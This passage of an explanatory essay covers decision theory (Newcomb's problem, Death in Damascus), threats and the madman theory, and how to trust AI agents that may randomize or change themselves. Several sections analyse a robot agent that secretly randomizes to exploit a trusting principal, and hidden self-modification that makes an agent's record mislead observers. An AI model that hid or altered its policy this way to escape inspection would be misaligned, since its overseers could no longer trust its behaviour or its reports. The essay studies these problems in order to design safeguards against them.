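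Anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted the direction of this change, though probably not its size. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same experience lowered tool use only from 58.6% to 47.1%. The changes came entirely from the history in the model's instructions, so deleting the history should reverse them. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had designed the rewards to move the models away from their trained behaviour.

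A change to an agent can be harder to undo if it is stored in several places. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original description of itself was careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with a description of a decisive agent that gives few warnings, and let the agent build up memories of users who praised quick answers. A second model rated how decisive the agent's advice was on a scale from 1 to 7. The original agent scored 2.0 and the altered one 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained.

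A predictor who read the restored description would therefore have expected a much more careful agent. But the experiment was small, with five test questions, one family of models and another model as the judge. Tallam also wrote the new description, so the agent didn't choose that part of the change. The agent's memories were still open to inspection, and a predictor who also read those would have had good reason to expect quick, confident advice.

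No agent in these experiments changed itself in order to become harder to predict, and no published experiment seems to have shown one doing so. The agents changed because they were following what had worked before or what users had praised. A predictor who can see those rewards has a clue to how such an agent will change, but would lack that clue if the agent were changing to escape prediction.

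## When others act on their forecast: rewards, traps and threats

A bank that expects a borrower to default refuses the loan, so the borrower never gets a chance to prove the bank wrong. The forecast here determines what the agent gets. Philosophers have studied an extreme version, in which a predictor that is almost never wrong acts on its forecast before the agent chooses.

### Newcomb's problem

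The physicist William Newcomb thought up the best-known puzzle of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

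People who take only the closed box point out that those who do this nearly always become millionaires, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000. Evidential decision theory supports them because it recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. People who take both boxes reply that the million is either there or not, and they get $1,000 more in either case. Causal decision theory supports them because it recommends the act with the best expected effects, and your choice can't affect a forecast already made.

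The two theories disagree even if the predictor is mediocre. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal would take both boxes in any version that could be staged with present methods. But of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the puzzle, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both, according to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in which Nozick answered their letters.

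*Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post, proposes a third option. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent tosses two quantum coins, which nobody can predict. It takes both boxes if both coins land tails, and otherwise takes only the closed one. If the predictor must predict the more likely choice, it will put the million in the closed box, because the agent has a 75% chance of taking only that box. The agent then gets the million every time and the $1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,000,250.

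More generally, an agent that takes both boxes with probability *q* averages $1,000,000 + $1,000*q* when *q* is below 1/2. Its gain over always leaving the $1,000 approaches $500 as *q* approaches 1/2. Above 1/2, the predictor leaves the closed box empty and the agent averages only $1,000*q*. The method also works against a less reliable predictor. If the predictor reverses its forecast at random 1% of the time, the agent with two coins averages $990,250, compared with $990,000 for always leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for always taking both.

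Nozick anticipated this. In his version, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects you to base your choice on a random event, so the agent with two coins averages only $250.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a milder rule. If the predictor thinks you will leave the $1,000 with probability *p*, it puts the million in the closed box with probability *p*. Your average winnings are then $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*). Lowering *p* by one percentage point loses you $10,000 from the closed box and gains you $10 from the open one, so the best value of *p* is 1.

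The agent's average winnings depend on which rule the predictor follows:

| Chance of taking both boxes | Predictor bets on the likelier act | Randomizers find the box empty | Predictor fills the box in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,250 | $250 | $750,250 |
| 49% | $1,000,490 | $490 | $510,490 |
| 75% | $750 | $750 | $250,750 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

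An agent that isn't sure which rule the predictor follows should be very reluctant to randomize. On average, tossing the two coins gains $250 if the predictor bets on the likelier act, but loses $999,750 under Nozick's rule. A 1 in 4,000 chance that the predictor follows Nozick's rule is enough to cancel the expected gain.

### Do these rules change the problem?

*Cheating Omega* objects that paying in proportion to the probability, as a reader suggested, would be a different game. Neal similarly calls Nozick's ban on randomizing unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that the box will be empty if you use logarithms to decide. People often randomize in games, so punishing them for it here does seem odd.

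But betting on the likelier act is also an extra rule. The predictor in the original story is almost always right, which is impossible with the agent with two coins. The best possible forecast of that agent's choice is right 75% of the time, and the best achievable accuracy falls towards 50% as *q* approaches 1/2. The original story doesn't cover such agents, so anyone who wants to include them has to add a rule.

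Neal also shows that randomizing can let you work out what is in the closed box, which you normally can't do while deliberating. If you have decided to leave the $1,000 with probability 80%, and you know that the predictor can foresee this and bets on the more likely act, you can infer that the million is there. This gives you a reason to ignore the draw and take both boxes, much as the guard was tempted to stay at gate A after drawing B. But if you would give in to that temptation, your real policy is to take both boxes, and a good predictor will have left the closed one empty.

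Neal notes that under Aaronson's rule, evidential decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000 for certain, while causal decision theory still recommends taking it for certain. So randomizing doesn't resolve the puzzle, although the predictor may be right only half the time under this rule.

How the predictor works can determine which rule applies. Suppose it runs copies of the agent, each of which tosses its own coins. If it runs one copy and acts on the result, it will fill the box with exactly the probability that the agent leaves the $1,000, which is Aaronson's rule. If it runs 101 copies of the agent with two coins and follows the majority, the chance that most of them take both boxes is less than one in a million, so that agent is almost certain to get the $1 million. Neal similarly concludes that a person may do best by randomizing if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations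 of their thoughts.

The agent with two coins gets the extra $250 without hiding its policy. It gains only because the predictor correctly forecasts its probabilities and then has to treat a 75% chance as a certainty.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem the predictor rewards the agent for one of the two forecasts, but in another well-known story the predictor is Death, who punishes the agent under either forecast. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the story to decision theory in 1978, and Armendt (2019) quotes it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

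Death follows an appointment book written weeks ahead from very reliable forecasts, and a person dies only if the book names the city they are in. The man is in effect playing matching pennies against a matcher who has already chosen and is hardly ever wrong. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he should expect Death to be there, so Damascus looks better. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning makes Aleppo look better.

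Many causal decision theorists say this back and forth ends when he prefers neither city and something other than reasoning breaks the tie. That doesn't save him if Death has foreseen how the tie will break.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a version in which the fee is $1, travel is free and the man values his life at $1,000. Ahmed's argument against causal decision theory then runs as follows:

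1. Death has already picked a city, and the man can't change it. Call the man's probability that it is Damascus *d*.
2. By causal decision theory, staying in Damascus is worth $1,000(1 − *d*) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000*d*. These add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more.
3. Wherever Death is, the coin has an even chance of sending the man to the other city. It is therefore worth $500 minus the fee, or $499.
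4. So causal decision theory never recommends the coin, whatever *d* is.
5. Yet a man who refuses the coin is certain to die, and one who buys it has an even chance of living.

If 1,000 men refused to buy the coin, all of them would die, whereas about 500 of 1,000 buyers would survive. Evidential decision theory recommends buying the coin at any price below $500. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) confirms this in a formal model, even if Death can toss a coin too.

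### Replies to Ahmed

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu makes an obvious reply: the man should keep his money and toss his own penny. If Death can't predict the toss, the man gets the same chance of survival without paying. For his argument to work, Ahmed has to assume that Death can predict every random choice except the merchant's.

Armendt mentions a harsher version by the philosopher Paul Weirich, in which Death abandons the appointment book and hunts down anyone who randomizes. This closely resembles Nozick's rule. Armendt regards such penalties as external restrictions on the agent, but also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

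A blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, shows how much depends on what Death can foresee. It compares someone who follows causal decision theory, and so ends up undecided until something breaks the tie, with someone who follows evidential decision theory:

| What Death can predict | Causal: chance of survival | Evidential: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 50% | 50%, after paying the fee |
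| Only the coin | 50% | 0% |
| Only the tie-break | 0% | 50%, after paying the fee |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The post concludes that causal decision theory does better in two of the four cases and worse in only one. This comparison is a little unfair because it assumes that a follower of evidential decision theory can't also leave the choice to an unpredictable tie-break. If they could, they would choose to in the first two cases, and would then do just as well.

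In Ahmed's own case, Death can predict only the tie-break, and the post argues that causal decision theory doesn't really recommend indecision there. For a man who knows that Death has foreseen the tie-break, staying undecided means certain death, so any definite choice looks better. But if he becomes sure that he will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee. No decision holds up under further thought, and the post suggests that the theory may have no answer, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable decisions. Buying the coin is the best of them by the measure the post proposes.

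That concession gives Ahmed much of what he wanted. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon describes the right response to this kind of instability as an open problem.

Lu also doubts that a predictor like Death is possible, because past behaviour is a poor guide to an encounter that has never happened before, and a simulation of the man's reasoning would show only that he ends up undecided. Lu thinks that even a perfect simulation couldn't predict what the man does next, because it seems random to him. This doesn't follow, because whatever breaks the tie may be only pseudorandom. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a man who relies on randomness that he can't predict but Death can.

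Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the keeper reads the kicker's face and muscles, and everyone agrees that the kicker should use the gadget. In the second, the keeper picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget in the second case would only leave a scar, because the keeper has already chosen, and that Death is like the keeper in that case.

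The comparison is persuasive mainly because we don't believe that a keeper with closed eyes could save 99% of penalties. If he did, and saved only half the kicks of players who used the gadget, a player who refused it would score 1 penalty in 100 instead of 50. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would do badly against Death, but blames the unfavourable situation they are in.

Soares and Levinstein also think the man should buy the coin, but they justify it with a different theory, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. Death forecasts the man by running something close to the same procedure, so if the man's procedure had chosen Aleppo, Death would have chosen Aleppo too. If the man lets the coin decide, Death can't predict his destination this way. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has fully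 worked out how to reason about a fixed procedure giving an answer it doesn't give, or how similar two procedures must be for the argument to apply.

The theories differ only on what to do once the forecast is fixed. If the man could commit to following the coin before Death made the forecast, causal decision theory would also recommend doing so, because Death could not then know which city to write down. Likewise, someone who expects to face Newcomb's predictor next year has a causal reason to become a person who leaves the $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can modify itself therefore has a reason to change its policy before such a predictor examines it.

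### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat also depends on a forecast by the person threatened. They will give in only if they expect refusing to be much more likely to bring harm than giving in. If harm is equally likely either way, they might as well refuse.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considers threats that would be terrible for both sides if carried out. Suppose a concession would leave the country demanding it 8 points better off and its rival 5 points worse off, while a war would leave each of them 100 points worse off. The rival won't believe that the country would deliberately start a war over this. But it may believe that refusing creates a 6% risk of war. That is an expected loss of 6 points, which is worse than a certain loss of 5, so the rival should give in.

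A smaller risk also does less damage if the threat fails. Suppose the rival misjudges the situation and refuses 10% of the time. If refusal meant certain war, the country making the threat would gain 8 in nine cases out of ten and lose 100 in the tenth, for an average loss of 2.8. If refusal carried only a 6% risk of war, the country would gain 6.6 on average.

If a country's leaders roll dice to decide whether to go to war after a rival refuses their demand, they have every reason to ignore a result of war, and the rival knows this. Schelling's answer is a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome. In a military crisis, an accident, a misread signal or a nervous officer could start a war that neither government wants. Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of such a risk. Schelling pictures the brink as a curved slope on which the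 danger of slipping grows with each step, not a sharp edge from which someone would have to jump.

One reader of *Cheating Omega* cites the Western troops in Berlin during the Cold War. They could not have defended the city, but they made it more likely that a Soviet invasion would lead to a world war. The reader adds that such uncertainty works almost as well as true randomness.

The guard with two gates could keep the probabilities secret, but brinkmanship works only if the rival knows them at least roughly. A rival who thought the risk of war was 1% would expect to lose only 1 by refusing and would not give in. So a randomized threat fails if it makes the threatener's policy unpredictable.

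It is also a dangerous habit. If a country ran a 6% risk of war in each of 20 crises, the chance of at least one war would be 71%.

### Parfit's drug

A person who is threatened can use forecasts too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that an armed man breaks into his house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The robber threatens to start shooting Parfit's children unless he gets the gold within five minutes, and the police are 15 minutes away. Giving him the gold is not safe either, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car.

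Parfit has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling around the room, saying that because he loves his children, he wants the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and begs him to continue. The robber can no longer get him to open the safe by any means, so the robber's best option is to escape before the police arrive. Parfit uses the case to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

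The drug works because the robber can predict that threats won't open the safe, which is the one thing that matters to him. Parfit is hard to predict in detail, and the robber could not guess his next sentence, but that unpredictability isn't what makes the drug work.

Suppose another drug gave Parfit a 30% chance of opening the safe if nobody threatened him and a 70% chance if somebody did. The robber couldn't be sure what Parfit would do, but he would still threaten him, because that would more than double the chance of getting the gold. If the chance were 30% in both cases, a threat would be pointless, even though Parfit's choice would be just as random as before. Parfit's protection comes from being unresponsive to threats, whether or not his choice is random.

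The robber must also be able to see the change. If he thought Parfit was still sane, he might shoot a child to prove that he was serious. Acting mad might work as well as the drug if the robber believed it, but a robber who suspected an act would test it, as this robber does by torturing Parfit. Parfit might hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but he thinks that risk is small because he has no gun.

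### Leaders thought to be mad

Some political leaders have hoped that seeming irrational would help them get their way in a crisis, because an opponent who thinks a leader is mad may believe a threat that no sane person would carry out. This idea is called the madman theory, and its best-known supporter was the American president Richard Nixon.

*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of apparent madness. Some leaders seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, while others seem not to weigh consequences at all. Either kind may appear to be limited to a single issue or to be part of the leader's character. According to an article on a Tufts University website, McManus concluded that leaders who felt strongly about only one issue could make some use of a reputation for madness.

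An opponent's reason to give in depends on how much it expects a concession to reduce the risk of attack. Suppose it thinks that an ordinary leader would attack 5% of the time after a refusal and never after a concession. A leader who is fanatical about one province might attack 30% of the time after a refusal and never once the province has been handed over, which gives the opponent a much stronger reason to give in. A wildly erratic leader might attack 30% of the time after a refusal and 28% of the time after a concession. He is the most frightening of the three to live next to, but giving in to him reduces the risk of attack by only two percentage points.

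McManus later tested the theory on a large number of leaders in *Crazy like a Fox?*, using news reports to measure how mad each was thought to be. A reputation for madness harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging others from starting a dispute. A slight reputation for madness sometimes helped in crises that had already begun. In later work, McManus (2025) reports that perceived madness makes threats more credible but also makes it harder for a leader to commit credibly to peace, especially when the reputation is very strong.

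These results fit the comparison well, but they come from history, where nobody assigns reputations at random. A leader may seem mad because of a long record of quarrels, and whatever caused the quarrels may also make the leader's threats fail. Experiments avoid this problem. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had. Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries, but it also harmed them significantly at home, which might cancel the advantage. People answering a survey may also not react as a government would in a real crisis.

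## Trusting an agent that may randomize or change

Promises, like threats, depend on what others expect the agent to do. Anyone who lends money or hands a task to an AI system relies on the same kind of forecast.

Kovařík and colleagues study the problem with a simple game. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. If the robot cooperates, the investment makes a $40,000 profit, which Alice and Bob split equally. If the robot defects, it keeps the loan, so Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. If Alice doesn't lend the money, both get nothing.

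When Alice can't examine the robot, Bob never does worse by sending one that defects, and often does better. Alice knows this, so she refuses, although both of them would prefer an honest deal to none.

### Paying to look inside

Suppose Alice can pay 2 to simulate Bob's robot before deciding whether to trust it, and the simulation shows exactly what the robot will do. Even then, Bob can't be counted on to send an honest robot. If he always did, Alice would skip the simulation to save the 2 and trust the robot blindly, so Bob would do better to send a thief.

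These temptations balance when Bob sends a thief 2% of the time. Blind trust then earns Alice an average of 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 17.6, and simulating earns her the same, 0.98 × 20 − 2 = 17.6. If she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates otherwise, sending a thief earns Bob an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20, the same as sending an honest robot. This is an equilibrium because neither of them can gain by changing policy alone, and both do far better than if Alice walked away.

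The share of thieves rises with the cost of simulation, and is 7% in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), which uses a cost of 7. The deal can still fail. If Alice expects a thief at least 90% of the time, simulating isn't worth even 2, so she turns down the deal, and Bob has no reason to send anything better.

Now give the robot a source of randomness that Alice can't predict, so that simulation reveals only its probability of cooperating, *p*. Trusting it earns Alice 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 100, on average. Bob can reason as follows:

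1. Alice will still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so there is no need to send one that always cooperates.
2. She will also trust one that cooperates 85% of the time. Trusting it earns her 2, which just covers the simulation.
3. By the time she decides, she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back, so she will trust any robot from which she expects to gain something.
4. The robot can therefore go down to *p* = 100/120, or about 83.3%. Bob then averages 33.3 instead of 20.

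At 83.3%, Alice gains nothing by trusting the robot and has lost the 2 she paid to simulate it. She can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate. She then has the same choice as at the start, to trust blindly or walk away, and she walks away. Making simulation cheaper doesn't help, because she would still lose whatever she paid for it. Bob earns nothing in this game, but he could have earned 20 if he had been unable to randomize secretly.

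Kovařík and colleagues prove that this happens in a class of games. If the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, as the robot does when it receives the loan, simulation that reveals only probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The proof assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. Bob can program his robot to respond harshly to every move except the one he wants Alice to make, and to reward that move just enough for her to choose it. Alice then gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself without simulating, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

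### When the probabilities are enough

Alice does better if she can trust the robot partially. In another version of the game, she can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. This halves the profit but makes it harder for the robot to steal:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Partial trust | Alice 10, Bob 10 | Alice −25, Bob 25 |
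| Walk away | 0 each | 0 each |

Partial trust earns Alice 35*p* − 25 on average. Full trust earns her 120*p* − 100, which is at least as much only if *p* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob lowers *p* below that, Alice switches to partial trust and his average falls from 29.4 to less than 15. So he stops at 88.2%, where trusting the robot earns Alice 5.9.

That is enough to make simulating worthwhile. If a simulation lowers Alice's payoff by 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a thief otherwise. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. Her average payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2.

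Lending half as much would not have helped. Alice would gain 10 or lose 50, the same ratio as with full trust, and Bob could still go down to 83.3%. The partial option has to offer a better ratio of gain to loss, and Bob has to value full trust enough to earn it. The robot must also be unable to tell which option Alice has chosen, or the negative theorem would apply again.

Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice and a robot playing for Bob each choose one of two projects or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1, and if they choose different projects, both get nothing. If they choose the same project, Alice decides whether to trust the robot. If she does and the robot cooperates, she and Bob get 20 each, but if it defects, Bob gets 40 and Alice loses 99. If she refuses, Bob loses 99, but she still gets 9 from the first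 project or 10 from the second.

Without simulation, Alice and Bob both stay out. The robot would defect, so Alice would refuse to trust it and Bob would lose 99. With simulation, Bob still lowers the robot's cooperation until trusting it is no better for Alice than refusing, at 90.8% cooperation in the first project and 91.6% in the second. But she now gets 9 or 10 if she picks the same project as the robot, and she can learn which one that is by simulating it. If simulating reduces her payoff by 2, she can average 7.8 and Bob 21.7.

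The third case is privacy, where it is better for Alice to learn less. Suppose Bob puts his profits in a password-protected account. If simulation revealed the robot's exact actions, Alice could predict the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If simulation revealed only the probabilities of those actions, a randomly chosen password would be safe. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games both players can gain from simulation that reveals probabilities, but not from simulation that reveals exact actions.

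These cases don't establish a general rule. Deciding whether this kind of simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard, so probably no method can decide this quickly for every large game. When simulation reveals only probabilities, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, so Alice and Bob may still fail to make a deal that simulation has made possible.

### Learning from a noisy record

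Most lenders can't simulate a borrower and have to rely on past behaviour. Suppose an observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have a cooperation rate of 99% or 90%. A cooperative act is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely at the 99% rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 1.1. A refusal is ten times as likely at the 90% rate, so it divides those odds by 10, which cancels the effect of about 24 cooperative acts. If the agent's rate is 99%, it takes about 42 observations for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

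Telling 95% from 90% takes about 180 observations, because the two agents behave more alike. Mistakes in the reports make them look more alike still:

| Agent's real rate, compared with 90% | All reports correct | 1 report in 20 wrong | 1 report in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 42 | 89 | 150 |
| 95% | 180 | 320 | 520 |

Randomizing also gives a dishonest agent an excuse. If an agent promises always to cooperate but does so only 95% of the time, its first refusal, which comes after 20 acts on average, proves it broke the promise. If it promises 99% and delivers 95%, it can blame each refusal on chance, and an observer needs about 73 acts to reach odds of 20 to 1 against its claim.

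Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that noise can eventually destroy a reputation. Their main example could describe a workshop that serves a new customer every day. With a trusting customer, the workshop earns 2 for careful work and 3 for careless work. With a wary customer, it earns 0 for careful work and 1 for careless work. Careless work always earns 1 more, so customers who know that the owner only wants money will be wary.

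But customers think the owner might be a perfectionist who always works carefully. They can't watch the work, and can judge it only imperfectly from the results. An owner who only wants money can imitate a perfectionist, and the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992 that such an owner, if patient enough, will average nearly 2 a day.

Cripps and colleagues prove that the imitation can't last forever. Suppose a perfectionist gets good results 90% of the time and a careless worker 60%. Customers who are 99.9% sure that the owner is a perfectionist will still be 99.6% sure after one bad result. The owner can therefore be careless for a day with almost no harm to their reputation, and will sooner or later do so. Over a long enough record, the careless days show up in the results, and customers work out what kind of owner it is. The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen,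 and a patient owner may work carefully for a very long time first.

The theorem covers only reputations for behaviour that the agent would not choose if everyone knew its real motives. It also assumes that others observe the agent's behaviour imperfectly. If customers could see the work itself, one careless day would expose the owner, and fear of that could keep the owner careful forever. However, Cripps and colleagues point out that perfect observation isn't enough if the agent being imitated chooses at random. If customers admire a workshop for working carefully on three randomly chosen days in four, a careless day doesn't expose the owner, because the admired rule allows for it. An agent that wants a lasting reputation for something it would rather not do therefore has a reason to choose a rule without randomness.

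A sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), extends the result to cases where the agent deals with the same partner throughout and can't tell what that partner thinks of it.

### Evidence about a former self

Self-modification is a further problem because the older part of an agent's record may describe a program that no longer exists. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of changing its policy after each act, and nobody else can see when it does. The chance that its last 180 acts all came from its present policy is only 16%. An observer who needs 180 observations to tell a 95% rate from a 90% rate will therefore seldom have enough from the present policy, however long the record.

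The possibility of change can also help a reputation last. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on something that keeps renewing people's doubts about the agent. Suppose the workshop might be sold at any time, so customers are never more than 95% sure that a perfectionist owns it. One bad result then lowers their confidence to about 83%, whereas it fell only from 99.9% to 99.6% when they were almost certain. An owner who wants their trust therefore has to keep producing good results.

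An agent that might change can never win complete trust from its record, but it has a stronger reason to behave well than an agent whose character everyone considers settled. This incentive works only if bad behaviour shows up in the results soon enough for others to react.

### Agents that others can partly read

People also judge one another by manner, expression and way of talking. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called agents translucent if others can read their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. He asked when such an agent benefits from being a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with anyone they take to be another conditional cooperator and defects against everyone else.

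Suppose two strangers each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other nothing. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and suppose everyone else always defects. Let *p* now be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognize each other, and *q* the chance that a defector exploits one.

Both kinds of agent earn 1 when nobody cooperates. A conditional cooperator gains 1 more by recognizing another, which happens with probability *rp*, and loses 1 when a defector fools them, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A defector gains 2 more by fooling a conditional cooperator, which happens with probability *rq*. Being a conditional cooperator therefore pays if

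*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, or *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled by a defector. If only a tenth are, the ratio must be above 11. The required ratio also depends on the payoffs. It rises with the gain from exploiting someone and the loss from being exploited, and falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable.

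An agent that can secretly change its disposition lowers *p* and raises *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio *p*/*q* is 4.5, and cooperating is worthwhile if at least 29% of the others are conditional cooperators. If hidden changes reduce *p* to 0.6 and raise *q* to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2, and cooperating isn't worthwhile even if everyone else is a conditional cooperator.

Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refines this argument by adding accidental exploitation, in which one conditional cooperator misreads another and defects. Suppose each agent has the same probability of reading any other correctly, and their readings are independent. With the payoffs above and half the population conditional cooperators, cooperating then does better than defecting if agents read each other correctly more than 75% of the time.

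Franssen still finds the argument defective. It may apply only to a single agent who chooses rationally when joining a population of people who just follow rules. If everyone chooses, *r* is no longer fixed. With the ratio of 4.5, if 40% of the population were conditional cooperators, the rest would have a reason to join them, but if only 20% were, those 20% would have a reason to stop.

*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, so perfect readability isn't available as a solution. For example, the two players in matching pennies can't both read each other's choice correctly and use it to win. The paper also models partial transparency, which avoids the contradiction and still leads to conditional cooperation.

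### Becoming easier to inspect

An agent that wants to be trusted can make itself easier to examine, for instance by publishing its code or adopting a simpler design. If simulation reveals exact actions, Alice and Bob can make their deal whenever simulating costs Alice less than about 16.7. Bob earns 20 at any cost below that and nothing above it, so he has a strong reason to make his robot just easy enough to inspect. Reducing the cost further benefits only Alice, who gains 1.2 for every 1 it falls. Bob could also pay her to inspect the robot, but Kovařík and colleagues note that she would then be tempted to inspect it carelessly and keep the money.

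Inspection can show how an agent will respond to situations that its record doesn't cover, but only for the version inspected. Rivals can also learn as much from it as partners can. If Bob removes his robot's hidden source of randomness so that Alice can predict its exact actions, a thief who examines the robot may be able to predict the passwords it generates. Simplifying an agent to make it easier to inspect may also make it less capable. An agent can limit these drawbacks by opening only one part of itself to inspection, such as the part that handles loans, but a partner then has to check that the hidden parts can't override that part.

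In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will easily prove their intentions by sharing code. If they resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may be no better at reading or rewriting their own code than people are at reading or rewriting their own brains.

Ordinary code can mislead readers too. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write an innocent-looking program with a hidden fault. The program had to check whether objects presented for disarmament were real nuclear weapons. The winning entry secretly changed how much data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

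Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible way to reveal only what a partner needs to know. These cryptographic methods let someone prove a statement without disclosing anything else. Someone first has to state precisely what the agent should prove, which is easy for "never transfers more than $1,000" and very hard for "acts in good faith".

### Draws that others can check

An agent that has to randomize can let others check afterwards that it followed its draw. Suppose a robot promises to cooperate 99% of the time. Before each decision, it and Alice could do the following:

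1. The robot picks a secret number from 0 to 99, adds a long random string, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. Anyone who has the original can recompute this short code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the original.
2. Alice sends the robot a number of her own from 0 to 99.
3. The robot adds the two numbers and keeps the last two digits. It may refuse only if these are 00.
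4. After acting, it reveals its number and the string, and Alice checks them against the fingerprint.

If the robot picked 37 and Alice picked 85, the sum is 122 and the result is 22, so the robot has to cooperate. Neither can steer the result, because the robot fixed its number first and Alice chose hers without knowing it. Alice doesn't learn the draw until the robot has acted, so this works even for an agent like the guard that needs to keep its draws secret.

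The robot can no longer blame its refusals on chance. If it refuses 5% of the time instead of 1%, Alice can expect proof of cheating after about 25 acts. Without the check, she would need about 73 acts to reach odds of 20 to 1. Because she can see every lapse, the robot's reputation can last. She must treat a failure to reveal the number as a broken promise, or the robot will stay silent when it has cheated.

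This requires a few extra messages per decision and a clear definition of what counts as cooperating. It doesn't improve the promised probabilities. Bob's 83.3% robot would pass every check, but Alice would still gain nothing by trusting it.

### Binding commitments

Bob could instead give a deposit to a third party, who will pay it to Alice if the robot defects. Defecting then earns him 100 minus the deposit, so any deposit above 80 makes cooperation the better choice. If Alice could prove a defection only half the time, the deposit would have to be above 160. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators to secure environmental treaties with such deposits, and suggests that they could work for peace treaties too.

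A deposit can protect Alice without her knowing anything about the robot's policy or past. If the deposit is at least 100 and she can always prove a defection, it covers her loss even if the robot changes its goals and no longer cares about money. But Bob has to tie up 100 to earn 20, and both need a trustworthy third party who can tell whether the robot has defected.

Assadi also describes "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. The bots need no outside authority, but each side has to be sure the other hasn't hidden a fault in the machine the way the contest winner did.

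Alice could also make the deal work by committing to simulate every robot and reject any that cooperates less than 95% of the time. Bob would then send a 95% robot, which would earn him 24 on average and leave her with 12 after paying for the simulation. But she would have to turn down a 94% robot even though she expected to gain almost 13 from it. She might manage this if she deals with many borrowers and they all hear about her decisions.

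### Notice of changes

An agent can also promise to announce any self-modification before it takes effect. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses a similar idea to explain why people cooperate more than self-interest seems to justify. In its model, when one player switches to defecting, the other may detect the switch and can then respond.

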